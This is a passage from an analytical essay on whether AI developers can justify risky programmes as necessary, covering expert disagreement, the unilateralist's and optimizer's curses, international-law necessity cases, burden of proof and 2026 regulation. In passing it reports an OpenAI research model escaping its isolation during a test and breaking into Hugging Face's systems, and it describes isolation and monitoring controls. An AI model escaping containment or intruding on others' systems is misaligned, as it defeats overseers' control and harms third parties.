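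The groups disagreed more about the long run and about what counts as a good argument. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger. This looks like the kind of disagreement Schoenfield describes, in which people apply different standards to the same evidence. A defender of uniqueness could answer that one of the standards is worse.

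The study was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so typical experts might have moved further. The institute recruited the concerned participants through the effective altruism community and through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Scientists in other fields don't always converge either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

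*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI risk by leading optimists and pessimists on a popular podcast, and found that they differed mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. This is a reason to doubt any claim by a developer that its critics merely have different values and that their estimates are therefore no evidence against its own. The critics disagree with developers about the risk estimates on which necessity depends.

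It is not yet clear from forecasting records which side to trust. Most of the study's own questions will not have answers until 2030. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 38 questions from the institute's earlier tournament whose answers are now known. Across four tests of AI progress, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them only 9.7%. But forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk.

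Experts and superforecasters have since moved closer on a related question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. On the survey's scale, 8 means a technology as important as electricity, and 10, the maximum, means one comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap shrank by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more. An important technology is not necessarily dangerous, however, and in September 2026 the institute still described forecasts of catastrophic risk from AI as varying "wildly".

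A developer has some reason to trust its own leaders. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to listen to those leaders about how capable the next systems will be, but a much weaker reason to accept their view of how dangerous the systems will be, because a person can predict that a technology will work without knowing what effects it will have.

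A developer cannot realistically wait for everyone to agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) predicts that experts will keep disagreeing until AI matches human abilities across the board or clearly fails to do so. By then, the developer would already have had to decide whether to build such AI.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each developer's estimate is reasonable, the outcome can be bad when several developers all act on their own. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can start a project that affects everybody, the most optimistic member can start it alone, and that person is likely to have overestimated its value. Their example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have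 introduced them, but it took only one, a grazier named Thomas Austin, who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Their model assumes that *N* agents all want what is best for everyone. A project has a true value *V*, and each agent's estimate is *V* plus a random error. The errors average zero and are independent of one another. Each agent goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

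1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose launching a system would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, and the errors in developers' estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one launches | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
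| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.44 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.54 |

With five developers, the launch is more likely than not, even though each has only a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to launch. No developer in the model is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether the launch happens, becomes less accurate.

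Real developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because developers read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. This weakens the unilateralist's curse. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five developers will launch falls from 58% to 41%. But when errors are shared, all the developers may be wrong together, so their agreement is weak evidence.

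People do seem to be subject to the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors, lawyers and elected policymakers. In each experiment, everyone who could impose a risky event had the same goal but different information. People often imposed the event when it seemed only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them less willing to act. This reluctance was usually too weak to prevent the curse, but it reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Those conditions describe the leading AI developers fairly well, so the curse may affect them less than the simple model implies.

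### Ways to lift the curse, and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways of following it.

The simplest response is for the agents to share their information and reasoning. Sharing may be impractical or dangerous, and it may not produce agreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions, and who know one another's conclusions, cannot disagree. But real people start with different assumptions, as the sceptical and concerned groups did.

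Agents can also correct for the curse without communicating. Careful bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because they know the winner is usually the person who overestimated it most. A developer can reason similarly. Its restraint changes nothing if another developer is going to launch anyway, so its decision matters only if all the others hold back. It should therefore ask what the project is worth given that everyone else has judged it harmful. On Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each of four agents should act only if her estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. For a project whose true value is −1, this reduces the chance that any of the four launches from 50% to 9%. A project with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

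The last remedy is to defer in action but not in belief or, in their words, to "comply in action, defy in thought". The agents could follow existing laws, hold a vote, or each act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, because height is unrelated to optimism. The next table compares some methods for five developers, assuming the same independent errors as before.

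| How the five decide | A harmful project (−1) goes ahead | A beneficial project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One of them, chosen at random, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse. If any member can block a project, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and good projects often fail. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

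In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for restarting the work. AI developers could also decide collectively, but a vote among them would be biased toward going ahead. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who judged a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Someone who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build probably did not found a company to build it. Letting everyone affected by the project vote would reduce this bias, but many voters would know little about the subject.

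*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse depends on agents who fail to allow for it. That is true of the model, and Bostrom and colleagues largely accept the point. But experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that most people fail to allow for the curse, at least without help.

A more serious objection is historical. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents who ignored majority opinion. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, he would probably not have leaked them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the historical record as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by offsetting this bias. They think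 science is much less deferential now.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch them. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. On this view, the case for acting alone is strong when a mistake would be small and would be caught, so Ellsberg and the entrepreneur are poor models for a developer that might cause a catastrophe.

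The model also assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, so it leaves out a common argument for building AI, which is that the developer's own launch would be safer than a rival's. If so, the developer's decision matters even if the rival is going to launch anyway, and the reasoning about auctions no longer applies directly. But the developer then needs to estimate how much safer it is than its rivals, and this estimate could be wrong too. If five developers each believed they were the most careful, at least four of them would be wrong.

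### Choosing the option that looks best

A similar bias can arise inside a single company. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. They imagine three options that are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will on average be 0.85, so the chosen option will seem more valuable than it is.

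Selection favours overestimates of a project's value in both the unilateralist's curse, where many people assess one project, and the optimizer's curse, where one person assesses many. The resulting disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, a pattern that Smith and Winkler confirmed in 2007 after correcting an error in their simulations.

A developer that draws up a dozen programmes and defends the one with the best figures will therefore tend to overstate how much risk that programme averts, understate its AI risk, or both. The usual correction moves each estimate towards the typical value for options of that kind, and moves less reliable estimates further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar article from a year later use a version of this method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

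The correction can change which programme looks best. Suppose a developer estimates that a fast programme would reduce total risk by 4 points and a slow one by 3. Suppose also that the true effects of such programmes average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimate for the fast programme is less reliable, with a standard error of 3 points against 1 for the slow one. After correction, the fast programme's expected benefit is 1.2 points and the slow one's is 2.4, so the slow programme now looks twice as good.

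The weak point of this calculation is the figure for a typical programme. A company choosing between oil wells can look at earlier wells, but nobody has a record of earlier attempts to build AI more capable than people. A developer that assumes such programmes typically do great good will correct its own estimate only slightly. Still, the calculation shows why an option needs a wider margin when its benefits are uncertain than when they are well established.

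### Doubt as an excuse

The discussion so far has covered only random errors. A developer's estimate may also be biased, because the developer has money and prestige at stake and experiments suggest that people interpret uncertainty in their own favour.

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked participants to choose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. One option gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, and the other gave each $5. About 74% chose the equal split. In a second version, participants still knew they would get $6 or $5, but not which choice was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% did not click. When the hidden payments were the same as in the first version, only about 38% chose the equal split.

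Later studies have repeated the main result. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues covering 6,531 participants, found that about 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. The opportunity to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. Some of this avoidance is inertia. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), Zachary Grossman found that 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the facts, but only 3% did when they had to click to avoid learning them.

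In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Christine Exley studied people who already had the relevant information. Participants put a value on risky payments to themselves and to a charity. They treated the two kinds of risk in much the same way unless they had to choose between their own money and the charity's. Then they became more averse to risk in the charity's payment and less averse to risk in their own. In *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (2020), Thomas Garcia, Sébastien Massoni and Marie Claire Villeval found a similar effect when the probabilities were unknown, which is closer to a developer's situation.

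These experiments involved individuals making decisions about small sums in minutes. A company has committees, lawyers and a reputation to protect, and its staff can object. But its decisions involve far more money, and a group does not always behave better than its members. Researchers at Boston College and the University of Pittsburgh found that 73% of people cheated to get extra raffle tickets when deciding with a partner, compared with 54% of those deciding alone. However, that experiment measured dishonesty, not how people judge uncertain evidence. The studies make it reasonable to suspect self-serving judgement in companies, but they do not show how large the bias is.

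Several leaders of AI developers have published estimates of AI risk far higher than the median expert's, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. If they are biased, the bias may show up more in their view of how much risk they avert, for which they have seldom given a figure. Estimates of averted risk are also the hardest to check, and the experiments suggest that people find excuses most easily where the facts are unclear.

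Grossman's result suggests an easy precaution, which is to send unfavourable test results to a company's decision-makers automatically. They would then have to make an effort to remain ignorant, which few people in the experiment did.

### Three rules for a disputed estimate

The invented developer and critic from earlier disagree about the total risk each option leaves. The last column weights their estimates equally.

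| Option | Developer's estimate | Critic's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Fast programme | 7% | 11% | 9% |
| Slow programme | 6.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

If the developer may act on its own estimate, it will run the slow programme. This rule is easy to follow and makes one body clearly responsible for the decision. It is also consistent with Kelly's view, if the developer has judged the evidence well. But it exposes everyone to the unilateralist's curse and gives the most freedom to the developer with the most favourable view of its own work. If the critic is right, the slow programme adds half a point to the total risk.

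A pooled estimate also favours the slow programme. Doing nothing would be better only if the critic's figures were given seven times as much weight as the developer's. There is some evidence that pooling works. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But that result concerns short-term questions, and the median forecast on AI progress would still have been too low.

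Pooling also requires a choice of method. The sceptical and concerned groups ended their eight weeks with forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product and which some forecasters prefer for very different probabilities, is about 1.5%. A programme that averted 5 percentage points of other risk would be proportionate if its own risk were 1.5%, but not if it were 10%. The result also depends on whose estimates are pooled, so a developer could get almost any answer by choosing its experts. The method would have to be fixed before anyone knew what answer it would give.

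The strictest rule permits a programme only if it is necessary on every reasonable estimate. This protects people from a developer's optimism, and it would forbid both programmes here, since each adds more risk than it averts on the critic's figures. But permission then depends entirely on the most pessimistic estimate that counts as reasonable. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom is reasonable, no programme could pass. The rule works like the requirement that all five developers approve, which blocked 58% of beneficial projects.

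If every choice had to be the best on every reasonable estimate, the developer would have no permissible option, because no option in the table is best on both sets of figures. Even doing nothing would be ruled out. It is best on the critic's figures, but on the developer's it leaves 3.5 points more risk than the slow programme.

A defender of the strict rule can answer that the necessity condition restricts only harm that people impose, and that a developer who builds nothing imposes none. This answer works for a company that stays out of the business, but not when stopping is itself an act that endangers people. A government that banned the slow programme would, on the developer's figures, expose its citizens to an extra 3.5 points of risk. A company that withdrew a system that hospitals relied on would similarly put people at risk. In such cases, each course of action is unjustified on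 some reasonable estimate, so the strict rule gives no guidance.

A weaker version of the rule, which decision theorists call minimax regret, avoids this result. For each reasonable estimate, the developer can work out how far each option falls short of the best one, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Option | Shortfall on the developer's figures | Shortfall on the critic's figures | Worst shortfall |
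|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.5 points | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Fast programme | 0.5 points | 9 points | 9 points |
| Slow programme | 0 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The slow programme wins easily, and it would still win if a point of AI risk counted up to three times as much as a point of other risk. The rule does not require anyone to decide how much weight to give the developer and the critic, but extreme estimates can still dominate the result, so someone must decide which estimates are reasonable.

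The answer also depends on which options are available. If the developer had never designed a slow programme, the worst shortfall would be 3 points for doing nothing and 9 for the fast programme, so it should do nothing. A developer that wants to go ahead despite its critics therefore has a strong reason to look for a programme that the critics would consider only slightly worse than stopping.

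## Who may judge a claim of necessity, and who must prove it

Choosing a standard for necessity leaves open who applies it. When an English jury judges a defendant by what he honestly believed, outsiders are applying a largely belief-relative standard. A developer could instead adopt a fact-relative standard and then decide alone whether it had met that standard. International law has dealt with this question for decades, because governments often say that an emergency forced them to break a rule.

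### The dams on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned much of its share of the work. It said the project endangered Budapest's drinking water and the plants and animals of the river plain, and it pleaded a "state of necessity". If that plea succeeds, a state is not responsible for breaking an international obligation.

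The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, rejected Hungary's plea of necessity in 1997. It held that necessity is an exceptional defence, that a state must meet all of its conditions, and that the state is "not the sole judge" of whether it has done so. The Court accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment. But Hungary had mainly shown that the effects of the dams were uncertain, and the Court held that fear of a possible danger was not enough. A distant danger can count as imminent only if the evidence at the time establishes that it is certain to arrive.

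Hungary also had other ways to protect itself. It could have tipped gravel into the river to replace what the current washed away, and treated the river water before supplying it to Budapest. These measures would have cost more, but the Court did not consider the extra cost decisive. It added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any case, because it had helped cause the situation. Hungary asked to slow the work in 1983, then asked to speed it up in 1989, three months before suspending it.

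The Court applied an evidence-relative standard, with a demanding level of proof and an outside judge, even though it wrote of the "objective existence" of a peril. It asked what the evidence had established by 1989 and declined to decide whose scientists were right.

The Court's treatment of alternatives applies well to AI. A developer could not call a risky programme necessary just because the safer one was expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of the company's computing. Under the Court's approach, that overhead alone would not make unmonitored training necessary.

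The requirement that the danger be certain is a poor fit for AI developers. Nobody can establish that a pandemic or a nuclear war is inevitable, yet a 10% chance of either would be well worth reducing. A developer held to this requirement could almost never plead necessity, however much risk its AI averted.

The requirement would also restrict the developer's opponents. Hungary was the cautious party in this dispute, since it wanted to stop a large project whose dangers were uncertain. A government that broke a treaty to halt an AI programme would have to prove the danger it feared in the same way.

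Czechoslovakia responded to Hungary's withdrawal by damming the river on its own territory. According to the United Nations' *Case Concerning Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, the Court held that Czechoslovakia was entitled to start preparing this alternative but not to put it into operation alone. A developer might claim a similar right to build a system if it does not deploy the system. But unlike an unfinished dam, which diverts no water, an AI model can do harm before its release. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model that the company had no plans to release escaped its isolation during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

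### The attacks on Iran's oil platforms

In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later, the United States destroyed one Iranian oil platform and badly damaged another. It attacked more platforms in April 1988, after an American warship struck a mine. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty, which allowed each country to take measures "necessary to protect" its essential security interests.

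The United States argued that it had in good faith considered the attacks necessary, and that the International Court of Justice should allow it some discretion. In 2003 the Court replied that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion. "Objective" here means that the Court does not defer to the state's own opinion. That does not require the Court to judge by facts nobody knew, so this ruling too is compatible with an evidence-relative standard.

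The Court also held that the United States had to prove its case. The Court did not need to find out who had fired the missile, because the American defence failed unless the evidence showed that Iran had. Mines found near the damaged warship had serial numbers matching those on other Iranian mines, and the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It gave little weight to the many publications that blamed Iran for the missile, because widespread reports may all come from a single source. A developer trying to prove how much risk its AI averts could not rely on many articles that all repeat one executive's forecast.

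To assess necessity, the Court looked at how the United States had behaved before it attacked. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on ships, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. Its forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity" outside the original plan. Both facts suggested that the argument from necessity came after the decision to attack. One could examine a developer's records in the same way. If its plans for a system discuss customers and competitors but never pandemics, a later claim that the world needs the system to prevent pandemics deserves less trust. The claim might still be true, since a programme can be necessary for reasons its makers never considered.

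The Court judged whether the 1988 attacks were proportionate by looking at the whole military operation they belonged to, including attacks on two Iranian frigates. The equivalent for AI would be to judge each release as part of its series, which would address Häggström's worry about risks that add up.

*The Oil Platforms Case*, a legal commentary, criticizes the judgment, concluding that the Court should not have dealt with self-defence the way it did and that its treatment was inadequate. But even a more lenient court could review a state's reasons without simply accepting them.

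### The "only way", and those who helped cause the emergency

The rule on necessity now appears in Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state may plead necessity only if its act is the "only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state that has contributed to the situation cannot plead necessity.

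The "only way" test is stricter than Lazar's, which weighs the extra protection an option gives against the extra harm it does. It is also less clear when the options protect people to different degrees. In the invented example, the slow programme averts 4 points of risk and the fast one averts 6. The fast programme is the only way to avert all 6 points, but it is not the only way to reduce the danger substantially, because the slow one does that too. A developer could therefore pass the test by describing its aim more ambitiously, and an outside judge would have to decide how much protection is enough.

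The condition about the international community is harder for developers to meet. The survival of humanity is an essential interest of every state, and a catastrophe from AI would plainly impair it. But the article does not specify whether a 3% chance of destroying something seriously impairs it, or whether the answer changes if the same act removes a 6% chance of destroying it in another way.

The bar on states that contributed to the emergency matters most to developers that say they must build advanced AI before somebody worse does. Häggström writes that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but did not trust DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI later led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company gave the others another rival to worry about. Under Article 25, none of them could easily plead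 necessity on the basis of the race itself. Hungary lost the plea without being found careless, so this bar goes further than the American criminal codes that withhold the defence from people who caused the emergency recklessly or negligently.

A developer could still cite dangers that it did nothing to create, such as natural pandemics. The bar is also arguably incomplete as a moral rule. Someone who negligently starts a fire may be the only person close enough to put it out, and may have to break a neighbour's door to do so. Her fault is a good reason to make her pay for the door, but she should still put out the fire. Similarly, a developer's part in starting a race affects what it owes other people and how far they should trust it, but not which of the remaining options is least dangerous.

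The comparison with states fails in other respects:

- Necessity in international law excuses a state from an obligation it already has. A developer may have no legal duty that forbids it to impose AI risk, in which case it has nothing to be excused from and nobody can call on it to prove anything.
- The Court gave its judgments eight years after Hungary stopped work and fifteen years after the last attack on the platforms. A review of advanced AI has to come before the launch, because after the worst outcome there would be no court and no one to compensate.
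- The Court has power over states only so far as they consent to it. No court has general power to hear a complaint by the world's population against a developer.
- The Court could decide the Danube case without settling the scientific dispute. Whoever judges a developer's claim would have to take a view on AI risk and averted risk, because little else is in dispute.

### Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive

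The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for AI. Most programmes will go ahead if critics must prove them too dangerous, but few will if developers must prove them safe enough.

Häggström places the burden of proof on developers, who should show before deployment that the risk is small. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Sensible passengers would refuse. Häggström thinks that Altman, deciding in 2025 whether to release GPT-5, had a stronger duty of restraint than the driver, because nobody knew the probability of disaster, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and the driver at least asked his passengers. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure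 seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

The taxi passengers have nothing to escape from, so the example leaves out any risk that the jump might avert. If a flood were coming up behind the car, jumping the bridge might be sensible, unless there was a safer road. Häggström's argument about the burden of proof would still hold, because the driver would have to explain why he thought the flood was coming and why he had not taken the safer road.

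Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary history. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have already invented several ways to destroy themselves. Klotz argues that general intelligence is therefore not proven to help a species survive, and that even well-aligned artificial general intelligence might create new dangers faster than it removed old ones. He applies the precautionary principle, which holds that precautions against serious or irreversible harm should not be postponed for lack of full scientific certainty. He interprets the principle as assigning the burden of proof rather than imposing a ban, so people who want to build such AI must show that its risks are manageable.

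The evolutionary evidence is weak. Klotz compares one species with whole groups of related species, and he concedes that we see only the groups that survived. But his conclusion about the burden of proof depends only on the premise that the danger is serious, irreversible and uncertain.

He considers the objection that intelligence can prevent extinction, for instance by deflecting asteroids or curing diseases, and calls it the most compelling one he faces. He answers that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction, and that any such benefit must be weighed against the new dangers intelligence creates. This is a good reply to someone who assumes that AI will avert a lot of risk, but it does not show that AI will avert only a little.

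The objection can be taken further, because delay also causes deaths, as Bostrom argues, and those deaths are just as irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has similarly argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulation has dangers too, so the principle forbids both acting and holding back.

Uncertainty alone therefore cannot determine who bears the burden of proof, but there are other reasons to place it on developers. The developer is claiming necessity to justify imposing a risk on people who have done nothing to lose their rights. It also holds most of the evidence and can run the tests. If critics had to prove the danger, developers would benefit from testing and publishing less. An outside decision-maker would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer could no longer act on its own estimate.

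Delay is also easier to correct than a catastrophe. A government that has waited too long can end the delay, although it cannot bring back the people who died in the meantime. This advantage shrinks if the delay could allow a disaster from which humanity would never recover.

Assigning the burden of proof still leaves open how strong the proof must be. The table compares each programme with doing nothing, on the assumption that either the invented developer or the invented critic from earlier has the right figures.

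| | Slow programme | Fast programme |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total risk if the developer is right | 3.5 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Change in total risk if the critic is right | 0.5 points higher | 9 points higher |
| How likely the developer must be to be right for the programme to break even | 12.5% | 75% |
| The same, if a point of AI risk counts double | 33% | 100% |

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which would work badly here. If the developer had a 40% chance of being right, this standard would block the slow programme, which would reduce total risk by 1.1 points on average. At 60%, it would allow the fast programme, which would raise total risk by 1.8 points on average. The criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, would block both programmes at either probability. A better approach is to set the level of proof by comparing the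 outcomes if the developer is right with those if it is wrong. This comparison includes the effects of delay, and it requires less proof from a developer with a cautious programme.

Even if it were certain that the developer was right, the fast programme would not be necessary, because the slow one leaves less risk on both sets of figures. A developer therefore has to prove something about its alternatives as well as its preferred programme.

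### Whether the public could consent

A developer would not need to plead necessity if everyone at risk had agreed to the risk. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman may not gamble with Häggström's life without his informed consent, just as a surgeon may not operate without a patient's. But he thinks the medical rule does not work for projects that affect everybody. If each person could refuse, one refusal would stop a project, and most of the technology that made people richer would have been blocked. If a project can go ahead despite refusals, some people bear the risk without consenting. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks it wrong to call this informed consent, because people cannot opt out.

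Häggström asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks developers need this consent even if no catastrophe follows, because their plans would transform work and the rest of society. In August 2025 he thought neither condition had been met. He also cited polls suggesting that a silent majority in Western countries wanted to slow the race towards superintelligence.

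An election would give a programme more legitimacy than a board meeting, but it has limits as a source of consent. Americans are only about 4% of the people whom an American developer's system might kill, and not all of them can vote. A majority that can choose a country's policy still cannot waive a minority's right not to be killed. Voters would also depend on evidence that developers largely control. Even a well-informed electorate, if it included many old and sick people, could reasonably prefer a faster programme than Häggström would accept.

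Consent to a risk also does not show that the risk is necessary. A patient's agreement makes a dangerous operation permissible even if she does not need it. If voters approved a fast programme, the people who voted against it could still object that a slower one would have protected them nearly as well. Most people at risk from AI have not been asked for their consent, so the developer has to rely on necessity.

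### Who decides in 2026

In practice, developers judge their own claims. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, among the most detailed sets of rules, forbids the release of highly capable models until the company has "sufficiently minimized" their risks. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company therefore decides how much risk is small enough. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the threshold for critical cyber capabilities.

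In September the company proposed something closer to a burden of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk like those that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

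OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company controls models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model passes through research, staff use and public release, and before each new stage a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

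The review has to establish different things at each stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model to behave well, so the argument for safety rests on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model on real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so the argument depends more on the model's behaviour in tests. After public release, the argument also depends on finding and stopping users who try to misuse the model.

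These reviews place the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as Häggström and Klotz recommend. But the company also decides how much proof is required and whether the evidence meets that standard. The outside evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026 can examine and publish some of the evidence, but the company still decides whether to launch.

The reviews also assess safety rather than necessity. A team can pass by showing that isolation, monitoring and the model's training keep the danger low. It does not have to show what other danger the model would reduce, or that a less capable model would not be enough. Developers do compare some alternatives. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI reorganised its research systems so that it could train frontier models without an internet connection, which it now considers the responsible way to train them. But it was comparing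 ways to run a programme, which does not show whether the world needs the programme.

The law requires more openness but does little to change who decides. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI published its framework in May 2026. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework covers foreseeable incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no maximum probability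 for such an incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating acceptable risk. Developers can sign it voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it and develop the most advanced models must define in advance the level of risk they will accept, justify that choice, leave a margin for error and go ahead only if the risk is within the limit. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the underlying duties from August 2026. Developers therefore set the limit first, and regulators can then challenge their reasoning.

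New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often decide whether a risk was unreasonable by weighing how hard it would have been to avoid against how valuable the activity was. A judge applying that clause might therefore have had to consider both averted risk and safer alternatives, which would have made the clause the closest to a necessity condition in any of these laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 with agreed amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. It was then due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

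None of these rules requires a developer to estimate how much risk its AI would avert or to show that a slower or less capable system would not be enough. They treat advanced AI as a hazardous product whose maker must manage its dangers. A developer can comply with all of them without arguing that the world needs its AI, and no official is responsible for testing that argument if the developer makes it publicly.

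This may change. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, it supports state legislation, including California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Independent assessors could check claims of necessity as well as claims of safety, but only if the law required it. The developer would have to give them estimates of AI risk and averted risk for its preferred programme, at least one slower programme and doing nothing. The assessors would then need a way to judge averted risk, which depends on pandemics, wars and politics as much as on AI, and few people who test AI models are experts in those subjects.
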